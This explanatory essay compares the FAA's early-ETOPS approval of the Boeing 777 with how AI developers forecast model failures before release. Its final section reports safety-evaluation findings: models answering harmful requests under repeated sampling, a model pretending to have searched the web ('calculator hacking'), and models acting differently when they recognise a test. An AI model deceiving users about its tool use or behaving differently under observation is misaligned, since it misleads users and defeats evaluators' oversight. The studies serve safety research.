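United had a different complaint, that its 777s too often left late or not at all. Schedule reliability measures this as the percentage of flights that leave without a significant mechanical delay or cancellation. It can fall because of a broken seat or cargo latch that poses no danger to the flight, and it doesn't count an engine failure over the ocean if the plane left on time.

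On February 13, 1996, Joseph O'Gorman, who ran United's fleet operations, wrote to Boeing that the 777 had been "a major disappointment". In the letter, which FlightGlobal published, he said the mechanical figure for the previous two months had been about double what United expected. He called the number of cancellations and pilots' reports of faults "intolerable", and attributed part of the trouble to a strike at Boeing.

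The Wall Street Journal obtained the letter, and The Seattle Times ran its story as *United Unhappy With 777* (1996). The story said that United's pilots had made five unscheduled landings since June, for reasons including a landing-gear door that would not close and an unusual loss of oil. Boeing's 777 chief, Ron Ostrowski, agreed that the letter was accurate but called it "business as usual". Norris reported that within 24 hours United was saying the 777 was outperforming every other new airplane it had introduced.

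Both descriptions can be true because United had set such a high target. Boeing had aimed for 98% from the start, a level that airlines normally expect after three years. Gordon McKinzie, who managed United's purchases from Boeing, told Norris and Kingsley-Jones that United's own target was 98.5% and that its lowest figure had been 96.5%. Mechanical trouble would disrupt about one flight in 67 at the target rate, and it disrupted about one in 29 at the low point. McKinzie later admitted that "we may have been unrealistic".

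Published comparisons with other airplanes conflict. Norris gave United's cumulative figure for the first three months as 97.7%, and Boeing told him the 767 had taken 18 months to reach that level and the 747-400 38 months. Aviation Week's *United* put the 777 below 95% at three months, behind the Airbus A330 at 98.4% and the A340 at 98.7%. The two sources may have counted delays differently. Both show the 777 doing better than the 767 and the 747-400, but Aviation Week's figures suggest Airbus had managed a smoother introduction without such a large test program.

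Many of the faults that annoyed United were in parts that the test flights had barely used:

- Passenger-door mechanisms froze in the first winter, and staff thawed them with a flight attendant's hair dryer. Water had collected around a cable seal. United said that nobody had opened those doors during the ETOPS flights.
- Springs broke in the guides that hold cargo containers in place. The test airplanes had carried no cargo.
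- Interference leaking through a crack in a door affected the reception of a radio antenna. The airplane could not leave unless all three antennas worked, so United canceled some flights.

The test flights also had no cabin crew working. McKinzie said that with people in the cabin, "we'd have discovered a few things a bit earlier." But that doesn't explain the springs in the main landing gear, which had been cracking "from day one", since the pilots must have raised the gear on most of the 1,000 flights.

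The equipment that Boeing and its suppliers had tested hardest gave less trouble. British Airways reported no reliability problems with the avionics and credited Boeing's systems laboratory. The auxiliary power unit had gone through more than 20,000 hours of tests, and its maker claimed an average of 33,000 hours between failures in service. But the units had flown only a little over 30,000 hours in total, so the claim must rest on about one failure.

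United's 777s had a schedule reliability of 97.9% after a year. After five years, Boeing reported 99% for the whole 777 fleet, by then more than 280 airplanes that had flown over 2 million hours.

### Later engine failures

In 1999 the 777's backup generators, which were meant to protect it on long diversions, failed several times and damaged the gearboxes that drove them, Norris reported. Two crews had to shut down engines, both apparently on Rolls-Royce-powered airplanes. Boeing proposed a new drive shaft that would break at a lower stress.

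In December the FAA ordered airlines not to dispatch any 777 whose backup generator had a sheared shaft. The order, published in the Federal Register (1999), also required a flight of at least an hour within the 60-minute rule after mechanics replaced both engines' generators. According to Aerospace Online's *Inflight Engine Shutdowns Prompt Immediate Inspections of Boeing 777 Backup Engine Generators* (1999), it covered 61 US airplanes and barred any one person from servicing both generators. This last rule guards against the same mistake being made on both engines, a shared cause that shutdown rates do not capture.

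Thai Airways stopped ETOPS flights with its six Rolls-Royce-powered 777-300s when their shutdown rate reached 0.046 per 1,000 engine hours, just below the 0.05 limit for 120 minutes. Flight International reported that Boeing and Rolls-Royce thought this was unnecessary. A single shutdown in about 22,000 engine hours would produce that rate, so the rate is weak evidence of the engine's reliability. The physical evidence was more worrying, because loose material inside the engine appeared to be damaging compressor blades, and inspectors found a damaged blade in another engine after only 97 cycles.

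In November 2001 the crew of a 777 flying from Brisbane to Singapore felt thumps and vibration from a Trent engine and shut it down when its temperatures rose. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Abnormal engine indications, Boeing 777, 9V-SRE, Tindal, Northern Territory* recommended a review of how airlines inspected certain compressor levers for cracks.

### The diversion to Kona

On March 17, 2003, a 777 had the kind of failure ETOPS was designed for. United Flight 842 was crossing the Pacific from Auckland to Los Angeles when the crew got a low-oil warning from the right-hand Pratt & Whitney engine, then a high-oil-temperature warning. They throttled the engine back to idle and, when the temperature kept rising, shut it down. The nearest airport was Honolulu, three hours away, but after checking the weather there they chose Kona, also in Hawaii, and landed safely. A bearing in the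 engine had failed.

Accounts differ on how long the airplane flew on one engine. DeSantis gives 177 minutes. Aviation Week's *Record Diversion* gives 192 minutes and reports strong headwinds and 255 passengers on board. Learmount reports that the FAA put it at 190 to 193 minutes and United at "just over 3h". Boeing confirmed that it was the longest single-engine diversion under ETOPS rules up to then.

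If the longer figures are right, the flight took longer to reach an airport than the 180 minutes United had planned for. That would not necessarily have broken the rules, since the limit assumes still air. But it would show how a headwind can use up the margin, as the engineers who reported to the FAA in 1987 had warned.

The crew and the airplane handled the diversion as Boeing had intended, much as in the eight test diversions. But one success is weak evidence of engine reliability. At a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, the other engine had about a one in 16,000 chance of stopping during the 3.2 hours. Even at ten times that rate, it would have kept running to Kona more than 99.9% of the time.

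### The 777 over the long run

DeSantis argues that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address. One possible counterexample is the British Airways 777 that came down just short of the runway at Heathrow in January 2008, after ice in its fuel clogged a heat exchanger. No one died. DeSantis excludes the accident because it happened during landing, outside the ETOPS part of the flight.

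That is technically fair, but ice in the fuel is a hazard of long, cold flights and can affect both engines at once. The commenter who told the FAA in 1993 that short test flights would reveal little about hours of extreme cold was worried about this kind of problem.

Later manufacturing faults also caused problems that no test of the original design could have found. In 2013, 18 years after certification, two engines on newer GE-powered 777s shut down in flight. Boeing and GE traced the failures to a bad batch of gearbox parts from an Italian supplier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, GE say faulty part caused shutdown of 777 engines in flight*, the batch may have affected about 118 gearboxes. GE told airlines to "detwin" the engines, so that no airplane would have a suspect gearbox on both sides.

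Boeing (2011) reported that by December 2011, 777s had flown more than 2 million ETOPS flights and were making over 22,000 a month. The FAA had by then approved some GE-powered versions for flights up to 330 minutes from an airport. These totals are only partial evidence of how well the tests of 1994 to 1996 worked. In February 2021, FlightGlobal counted 1,539 passenger and cargo 777s in service or storage, and 70% of them were later versions with more powerful GE90s that had not gone through the original program. Only 127 had Pratt & Whitney engines. That month the FAA ordered emergency inspections of those engines, and Japan and the UK banned 777s that used them.

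GE's more recent figures concern delays. Hurm (2020) reports in *The GE90 engine celebrates 25 years of service* that the GE90 family had passed 100 million flight hours with a dispatch reliability of 99.97%, and GE Aerospace gave 99.98% on the engine's 30th anniversary. By the definition GE used in 1997, the later figure means the engine delayed or canceled about one flight in 5,000. A twin whose engines were at the 0.02 shutdown limit would lose one of them on about one eight-hour flight in 3,000, and an in-flight shutdown would not count as a departure delay. A high dispatch figure therefore doesn't establish a low shutdown rate.

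## Was it the tests that made the difference?

The 777's engines rarely shut down in their first years with airlines, but that alone doesn't show the tests were the reason. Boeing might have designed an airplane that would have done as well with half the testing. Boeing later put another twin through most of the 777's program but left out the 1,000 flights, which gave the FAA something close to a comparison. The FAA examined both records in its 2003 Federal Register review, where it also rewrote the 777's test requirements.

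### A 737 without the 1,000 flights

The other airplane was the 737 Next Generation, a redesign of Boeing's smaller twin with a later version of the CFM56 engine. In 1994, before the 777 had its type certificate, Boeing asked the FAA to treat the new 737 as an early ETOPS airplane too, but with fewer tests. The FAA wouldn't agree to cut the flight tests while nobody knew whether the 777's program would work, and it never wrote special conditions for the 737. Boeing went ahead with the parts of the program it had offered to do.

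Boeing reviewed the problems of earlier airplanes, as it had for the 777. It ran a deliberately unbalanced engine for 3,000 cycles, with three simulated 180-minute diversions, and ran the auxiliary power unit for more than 3,000 cycles in heat and cold. Southwest Airlines' own crews and mechanics carried out a 50-flight demonstration. Boeing's other flight tests included 61 ETOPS flights and three real 180-minute diversions on one engine. Two engines shut down during the flight tests. The FAA traced one shutdown to a false indication in the electronic engine control, which Boeing fixed with new software, and the other to an inappropriate test condition. The FAA judged that the tests had revealed no significant design problem.

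Instead of the 1,000 flights, Boeing proposed that airlines fly the 737 for 15,000 engine hours before Boeing asked for 120-minute approval. It projected that three airplanes would each have made more than 1,000 flights by then. Its projection of more than 20,000 flights for the whole fleet can't have been right, because a twin-engine airplane accumulates 15,000 engine hours in 7,500 hours of flying, so the flights would have averaged about 22 minutes each.

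For the new 737, the FAA accepted 15,000 hours instead of the usual 250,000, because the plane was a derivative of older 737s that already had 120-minute approval and Boeing had handled the 777's early faults well. The FAA thought that the service hours and the three diversions more than compensated for the missing flight test. It also cited the 777's special conditions, which it said had "now been validated through actual service experience".

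The first of the new 737s entered service in December 1997. After 45 days its dispatch reliability was 98.96%, better than any earlier Boeing airplane's. The fleet reached 15,000 engine hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. On May 9, while the FAA was still assessing the airplane, a crew shut down an engine. Another shutdown followed in May, three in June and one in July.

| Date | Engine hours flown | Shutdowns so far | Rate per 1,000 engine hours |
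|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| May 9, 1998 | about 30,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| End of June 1998 | about 59,000 | 5 | 0.085 |
| Approval, about a year after entry into service | over 300,000 | 6 | 0.020 |

The 59,000-hour figure comes from dividing the five shutdowns by the rate the FAA reported. That rate was well above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval and more than four times the 0.02 limit for 180-minute approval. Three design faults had caused the six shutdowns, and the fleet was growing so fast that new failures occurred before Boeing and the engine maker could correct the known faults. The FAA put off approval until the companies had the faults under control. By then the 737 had flown more than the 250,000 hours that Boeing had hoped to avoid.

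### What 15,000 clean hours were worth

An engine as bad as the 737's at its worst, with a steady rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, would average 1.275 shutdowns in 15,000 hours. Its chance of having none, and so meeting Boeing's condition, is e^(−1.275), or about 28%. An engine exactly at the 0.02 limit would meet the condition about 74% of the time. Meeting it therefore doesn't help much in telling a good engine from a bad one.

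The 737 also flew for much longer without an engine shutdown than Boeing had asked. Its first shutdown came at about 30,000 hours. At a steady rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours, the chance of going that long without one is only about 8%. The European regulators had wanted 20,000 hours of service from the derivative engines on the 777. The 737's engine was also a derivative, and it would have passed that test. It would have failed at 50,000 hours, the figure for a new engine, because it had had at least two shutdowns by then.

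Some of the faults probably took time to develop, and in April the fleet was too young for them to have appeared. If the five shutdowns had fallen at random over the first 59,000 hours, the chance of all five landing in the second half would have been only about 3%, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. The cause makes little difference to a regulator, because either way the short record made the engine look more reliable than it was.

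### What the FAA concluded

The FAA doubted that the missing 1,000 flights on one test airplane would have exposed the 737's faults, since nearly 30,000 engine hours on many airplanes had not. If the test flights had averaged an hour and a half, 1,000 of them would have added only 3,000 engine hours. Even at a rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance of at least one shutdown in that time would have been less than one in four.

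The FAA concluded from this that significant failures during certification tests may show that an airplane isn't ready for ETOPS, but a lack of them doesn't assure that it is ready.

This was a retreat from the FAA's 1994 position that the special conditions would produce reliability equivalent to what it had previously accepted on the basis of airline service. It now wrote that the design and test requirements "do not assure a level of reliability" equal to that. They provided a design sound enough for the FAA to manage the fleet safely once airlines were flying it. Much more of the case for early approval therefore rested on tracking and fixing problems.

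The 737's recovery is good evidence that tracking and fixing faults can work. Its final rate implies that the fleet had no more shutdowns after July, in what must have been more than 200,000 engine hours. At a rate of 0.085, it would have had about 17. Even at the 0.02 limit, it would have had only about a 2% chance of having none, so the corrections had almost certainly removed the main faults.

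The faster a new fleet builds up flying hours, the more engine shutdowns it can have before a fault is fixed. In the 12 months to October 1996, the 777's Pratt & Whitney engines ran for about 111,000 hours, while the 737 fleet flew nearly three times as many in its first year. If a fault shut down engines at a rate of 0.085 per 1,000 engine hours and took three months to fix, airlines would see two or three more shutdowns in that time at the pace of the Pratt & Whitney 777s, and about six at the 737's pace.

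The FAA concluded that above some rate of growth, managing problems this aggressively could become "resource prohibitive", and that the maker of a fast-selling airplane might find the old service requirement cheaper. A fast-selling airplane also meets that requirement sooner. The 737 fleet passed 250,000 engine hours in about a year, which the early 777s could not have done.

The FAA still believed that the 737 would have been safe if it had been approved for ETOPS before its first shutdown. Boeing's reporting system identified the faults promptly, so the FAA could have ordered airlines to fix them before any further ETOPS flight, or withdrawn the approval.

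The arithmetic gives this some support. At 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a two-hour diversion, a twin would lose both engines to unrelated causes about once in 35 million flight hours, roughly three times the rate the FAA's target allowed. But the fleet flew only about 135,000 hours between its first shutdown and its approval. Even if the rate had stayed at its peak and every airplane had been two hours from an airport throughout, the chance of such a double failure would have been about one in 250. Engineers would have had time to act, as long as none of the three faults could stop both engines on the same flight.

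The FAA ultimately concluded that its experience with both airplanes "confirms" that the five elements, together with its normal oversight, make up for the missing service record. The 777's experience supports that conclusion, but the 737's supports it less directly because airlines never flew it on ETOPS routes during the months when its engines were failing.

### What two airplanes cannot settle

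The comparison can't show whether the review of past problems or the 3,000-cycle run helped, because both airplanes had them. The closest example of an airplane without a special program is the Airbus A320, whose engines shut down only twice in its first two years.

The 737 and the 777 also differed in many ways besides the 1,000 flights. The 737 was a derivative airplane that airlines flew on short routes, while the 777 was a new airplane for long routes. Flight length greatly affects the hourly shutdown rate because most shutdowns happen during take-off and climb. If 737 flights averaged an hour and a half and 777 flights six hours, a 737 engine at its peak rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have shut down about 0.13 times per 1,000 flights. The 777's Pratt & Whitney engine, at its own peak of 0.018, would have shut down about 0.11 times per 1,000 flights, which is nearly the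 same.

The 737's shutdown rate over its whole first year, 0.020, was also about the same as the combined peak rate of the 777's three engine types, 0.019. If a few of the 777's near misses had ended in shutdowns, the two records would look even more alike.

The evidence doesn't show whether the 1,000 flights made the difference. It does show that a twin-engine plane can complete the 3,000-cycle run, fly three long diversions on one engine, and still enter service with three faults that shut down engines.

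### Capability instead of reliability

In December 1999 Boeing applied to add two longer-range versions of the 777, the 777-200LR and 777-300ER, to its type certificate. Their GE90 engines were much more powerful, with 110,100 and 115,300 pounds of thrust. Boeing wanted to drop parts of the original test program that it considered unnecessary, and the FAA agreed to some of its requests. The amended conditions took effect on October 8, 2003. All four commenters on the proposal agreed with the FAA, whereas two had opposed the original proposal.

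| Requirement | 1994 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000-cycle engine run | Required, but the conditions did not call for a teardown | Required, with a complete teardown and an analysis of every abnormal condition |
| Flight test | 1,000 flights by one airplane for each engine type | Long flights and diversions by one or more airplanes, with no set number |
| Well-used engine | On the test airplane for at least 500 flights | Not required |
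| Engine inspection after the flights | Not required | Visual inspection, outside and inside |

The FAA changed the teardown requirement because it found that inspectors had seen, and dismissed, signs of later failures on the original test engines. Instead of just calling a condition minor, engineers now had to work out what would happen if it occurred on an airline's engine, and correct anything that could lead to a shutdown. Boeing also asked to remove the word "complete" from the description of the nacelle in the test. The FAA kept it, because someone might otherwise run the test without, for example, a working thrust reverser. It allowed only the differences needed to fit instruments and attach the engine to the stand.

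The flight test changed more. According to the FAA, only 91 of the original 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more. Airline crews were due to fly 90 of the 1,000, so they probably flew nearly all of the long ones. The FAA now wanted more time in long, cold cruises, where trapped water can freeze and engine parts can bind. Neither problem is likely on a test stand at sea level.

The FAA described the change as a move from demonstrating "reliability" to demonstrating "capability". Reliability is how often something fails, which takes many hours to measure, while capability is whether the airplane can do something at all, which a few attempts can often show. If the auxiliary power unit can't start after eight hours at high altitude because water has frozen in a line, one long flight would probably reveal the problem. But if the unit fails to start once in 200 attempts, 20 long flights would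 have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The amended requirements therefore set no number of flights and instead list conditions that might expose a flaw quickly:

- The airplane has to fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine, shared evenly among the test engines, and divert with other systems failed.
- Crews have to simulate airline flights of the longest expected duration between a variety of airports, including the climbs to higher cruising altitudes that a heavy airplane makes as it burns fuel.
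- The airplane has to sit repeatedly in humid or bad weather on the ground and then cruise for a long time at altitude.

A capability test covers only the conditions someone has thought of. Routine flying also exposes an airplane to mistakes that nobody planned, which was one purpose of the 1,000 flights. Maintenance errors caused half of the 777 shutdowns that the FAA had reviewed. The FAA argued that the separate program for checking maintenance procedures would deal with these errors and that mechanics could demonstrate the normal tasks in far fewer than 1,000 flights. That may be true, but the FAA's own list of events gave more reason for concern about maintenance than about cruise. The 1,000 flights hadn't prevented those errors either, though.

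The FAA also came to claim less for the 3,000-cycle run. In 1994 it said that 99% of shutdown problems occurred within 3,000 cycles. In 2003 it cited Boeing data from the early 1990s showing that 95% of new significant failures did. The two figures may count different things, but the lower one implies that more failures remain for the tracking system to catch.

### The 2007 rule

The special conditions applied only to the 777. In January 2007 the FAA turned the method into a general rule, which a working group of more than 50 people from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and regulators had spent two years drafting. According to the FAA (2007), ETOPS flights had grown from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, and engines were shutting down less than half as often as in the 1980s. The agency no longer wanted to regulate such a large activity as an exception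 to the 60-minute rule. It also extended some of the requirements to passenger airplanes with three or four engines, including Airbus's A340, when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

FAA's *Appendix K*, the part of the rule that covers airplane design, gives the maker of a twin three routes to approval:

- On the service route, the fleet must normally fly at least 250,000 engine hours first.
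- On the early ETOPS route, the maker does the extra analysis and testing instead.
- The last route combines some airline service with early ETOPS work, much as Boeing had tried to do with the 737.

The FAA therefore kept the combined approach available even after the 737 had shown how a short service record can mislead.

The rule keeps the old circular's maximum shutdown rates and adds one of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours for approvals beyond 180 minutes. A maker that uses the early ETOPS route has to design the engine installation to achieve the same rates. This partly restores the numerical limit that a commenter asked for in 1993, but only as a design target, because tests still can't demonstrate it. The maker has to keep the fleet below the limit only once the fleet has flown 250,000 engine hours. European regulators had worried that one early shutdown would put a new airplane in breach,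 and the A320's high early rate suggests it could. The FAA replied by pointing to the 250,000-hour threshold.

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities also wanted the limit on engine shutdown rates for flights beyond 180 minutes to fall gradually, from 0.014 at three hours to 0.01 at ten. The FAA preferred a single limit, low enough that engine reliability would no longer decide how far from an airport an airplane could fly. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the chance of losing both engines by three quarters, so a ten-hour diversion at 0.01 carries slightly less risk than a three-hour diversion at 0.02. Beyond 180 minutes, something else would set the time limit, such as how long the cargo hold's fire suppression lasts.

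Shutdown rates also depend on what counts as a shutdown, and the FAA tightened the definition. Briefly cycling the engine start control to clear a stall counts, even if the engine runs normally for the rest of the flight. An engine that goes out and relights automatically doesn't count, nor does one that keeps running but can't produce the thrust the crew wants. An engine type can therefore cause crews many problems and still have a low shutdown rate.

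The European authorities and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority objected that the rule was too prescriptive and that regulators should agree with each applicant on how to prove reliability. In the 1990s Europe had been stricter than the FAA about how soon the 777 could fly long routes, but now it wanted makers to have more freedom in how they earned approval. The FAA replied that nearly all its experience came from two manufacturers, that it expected applications from many more, and that it wanted them to use methods that had already worked. Makers could still propose an alternative.

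Other regulators accepted the idea too. *CAAP 21*, guidance from the United Arab Emirates' civil aviation regulator (GCAA), treats 180-minute approval at entry into service as feasible if the regulator is satisfied that the maker has completed the approval plan.

### The 777-300, the 787 and the A350

The 777-300, a longer version of the 777, was the first airplane to benefit from the 777's tests. It won ETOPS approval in May 1998, the month the 737's engines began to fail. It needed less testing than the first 777s before entering ETOPS service because related engines already had a service record.

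The FAA grounded Boeing's next all-new airplane, the 787, in January 2013 after lithium-ion batteries overheated on two airplanes, a problem that no engine test would have found. The 2007 rule also covers systems other than engines. It distinguishes systems whose design depends on the number of engines from others, such as cargo fire suppression, whose failure could still endanger a long flight. But the shutdown rate, the most familiar measure of ETOPS reliability, doesn't measure battery reliability.

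In April 2018 the FAA restricted 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines to routes within 140 minutes of an airport. Rolls-Royce had reported that if one engine failed, hours at high thrust could make the other fail before the airplane landed. The usual risk calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but in this case the first would contribute to the second.

Airbus opposed early ETOPS in the 1990s, but in October 2014 European regulators approved its A350-900 for diversions of more than 180 minutes, before Airbus had delivered one to an airline.

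### The 777-9 in late 2026

The 777-9, the largest 777, is the current test of this method. The original 777 went from its first flight to 180-minute approval in about a year. The 777-9 first flew in January 2020 and still had neither a type certificate nor ETOPS approval in the autumn of 2026, partly because of a problem with a seal in its General Electric GE9X engines.

The engine had been certified in September 2020, after about 5,000 hours and 8,000 cycles of testing, according to iXBT Live's *В США сертификация лайнеров Boeing 777-9 будет зависеть от одобрения авиадвигателей GE9X* (2026). In February 2026 GE said it was looking into the durability of the engine's mid-seal, and tests showed that the part would not last as long as required. GE redesigned the seal and began shipping engines with the new version to Boeing in August.

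The cycles don't mean that the ETOPS method failed when the seal did, because Boeing had not yet begun the ETOPS flights, and GE found the problem before any airline had the engine. But 8,000 cycles is well over twice the length of an ETOPS engine run, and the weakness still came to light more than five years later.

The seal then delayed the ETOPS tests. iXBT's *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (2026) reported that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in September that some flight tests might move into 2027 because the engine needed more testing than Boeing had first estimated. According to CAPA's *GE Aerospace expecting FAA certification for engines with upgraded mid-seal* (2026), the FAA would not clear Boeing to begin the ETOPS flights until the plan for certifying the seal was complete.

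On October 22, the FAA clarified that the engines on the ETOPS test flights don't need the new seal, but that it won't certify the airplane until it has approved the part. This lets the flights begin sooner, but the engines tested will differ from the ones airlines will get. The 777's first Pratt & Whitney shutdown followed the same kind of change, a new oil line that had not been through the tests. The risk here may be smaller, since GE can run the seal on the ground for as many cycles as it likes, but ground runs would be less likely to reveal a fault in how mechanics install it.

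GE's finance chief said in September that he was confident the seal would not delay the airplane's entry into service, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* (2026), and GE hoped to have the part approved by the end of the year. Other tests continued. On November 3 a 777-9 landed at an airport 3,104 meters above sea level in Bolivia for high-altitude trials, as VietnamPlus' *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới* reported, and Boeing still aimed to deliver the first airplane to Lufthansa in 2027. Later that month, the summary of Aviation Week's podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) described certification as "heading for yet another delay".

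Boeing plans to have 180-minute approval when the 777-9 enters service. If the ETOPS flights run late, it could deliver the airplane first and finish them afterward, as it did with the GE90 version in 1995. Lufthansa would then have to keep the 777-9, one of the longest-range twins in the world, within an hour of an airport.

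## What is offered for AI systems in place of a track record?

Boeing's test airplanes flew about one-fortieth of the engine hours the FAA normally wanted. A company about to release a new language model faces a wider gap between testing and use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a developer that tests a model on a million prompts before users send it ten billion. If one prompt in a hundred million made the model comply with a request it should refuse, the tests would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, and users would run into it about a hundred times.

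Writers on AI approval do not appear to have compared it with ETOPS. The nearest published argument concerns airplane software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests might give a new type about 1,000 flights, while its fleet may go on to make 100 million or more. A regulator can therefore hope for confidence only in the first six months or so of service, when few airplanes are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six.

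The Aviation Week opinion article *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety* favors comparing AI systems with pilots. Examiners rely on ground school, flight school and a check ride, without studying the neurons in a pilot's brain, and the article suggests something similar for AI. But examiners also have decades of experience with how pilots who pass go on to fly, and nobody has that experience with a new kind of AI system.

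### Evaluations

The most common evidence is an evaluation, a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does. Developers run evaluations themselves and publish results in "system cards", documents that accompany a new model. Governments have also set up agencies for this work, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which develops assessment methods to help the people responsible for critical systems (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*).

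Some evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A few successes can settle that, as in the FAA's later tests of capability. Measuring how often a model misbehaves takes far more testing, and the result depends on who chose the prompts. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Its GPT-5.4 model gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in that set, but graders found harassment in only 63 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary use.

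Most evaluations also collect only one or a few answers to each prompt, although a language model can answer differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. With one answer per request, four of the five models gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of requests. The researchers then collected 10,000 answers to each request and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

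| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and even a good judge makes mistakes over 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would flag 63% of the requests. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, which suggests a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 50,000, so most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is probably real. A model's users might together ask 10,000 times, though no single user is likely to.

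Multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries it is expected to receive gives the expected number of failures after release. At one failure per million queries, a model that gets a million queries a day would fail once a day on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers to prompts the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. Engine shutdown rates similarly depend on what counts as a shutdown.

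### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers have tried a test closer to the 777's simulated airline flights. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including harassment and deceiving the user about tool use.

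The share of bad replies in each category is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders score real conversations with it, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the actual results. They hoped that real conversations would not look like tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For the first three releases, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions in advance, much as Boeing had to submit its failure analyses before testing. After the model's release, they improved the method and registered new predictions before looking at the outcomes.

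| What the researchers compared | Number of comparisons | Simulation | Rival forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether disallowed content rose or fell, where its rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 13 | right in 12 | Challenging Prompts right in 7 |
| Whether disallowed content rose or fell, all cases | 27 | right in 20 | Challenging Prompts right in 16 |
| GPT-5.4's rate of each misbehavior, where it changed by at least 1.5 times | 11 | closer in 8 | previous model's rate closer in 3 |
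| GPT-5.4's rate of each misbehavior, where it changed less | 9 | closer in 3 | previous model's rate closer in 6 |

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts. The researchers had also predicted that it would beat a much cruder forecast, that each misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, but it didn't on their chosen statistical test (p = 0.66). The last two rows help explain why, since most of the simulation's advantage came where the rate changed a lot. A developer doesn't know before release which rates those will be.

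As with a derivative engine, the predecessor's record was informative. For GPT-5.4, it was about as good a guide as a careful test of the new model. This weakens the case for replacing a track record with tests, though a predecessor's record would be of little use for a model that differed sharply from it.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error to differences between their test setup and ChatGPT, which they say they have since addressed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The 777's ground runs had a similar limitation, because they couldn't reproduce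 conditions at altitude.

Simulation is harder for "agents", models that edit files, run programs and use online services. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. When the simulator had a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Convincing a judge model is a weaker result than showing that the simulation's forecasts come true.

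Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people given free access to ChatGPT contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the older conversations, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given misbehavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

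This kind of testing cannot reliably detect very rare failures. By the study's calculation, its audit for new kinds of misbehavior, which covered about 700,000 replies, was reliable only for behavior that occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. A catastrophe that happened once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a paper from outside OpenAI, makes the same criticism.

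### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate failures that testers have never seen. They measure the chance that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, because a prompt that gets a safe answer in a test may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one. Testers can find that chance by sampling many answers or, in some cases, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

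The method converts each prompt's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). It takes the ten highest scores in the test set and plots each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The researchers found that these points often lie close to a straight line, so they extend the line to estimate the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is the chance for the riskiest prompt, then on the straight line each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p by the same proportion, here a third. It falls from 6.9 for 100 prompts to 4.6 for 1,000, then to 3.1 for 10,000 (a 4.6% chance) and 2.0 for 100,000 (a 13% chance). The forecast would therefore be that 100,000 prompts will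 include one that gets a harmful answer about once in eight tries, although no test prompt came close to that rate.

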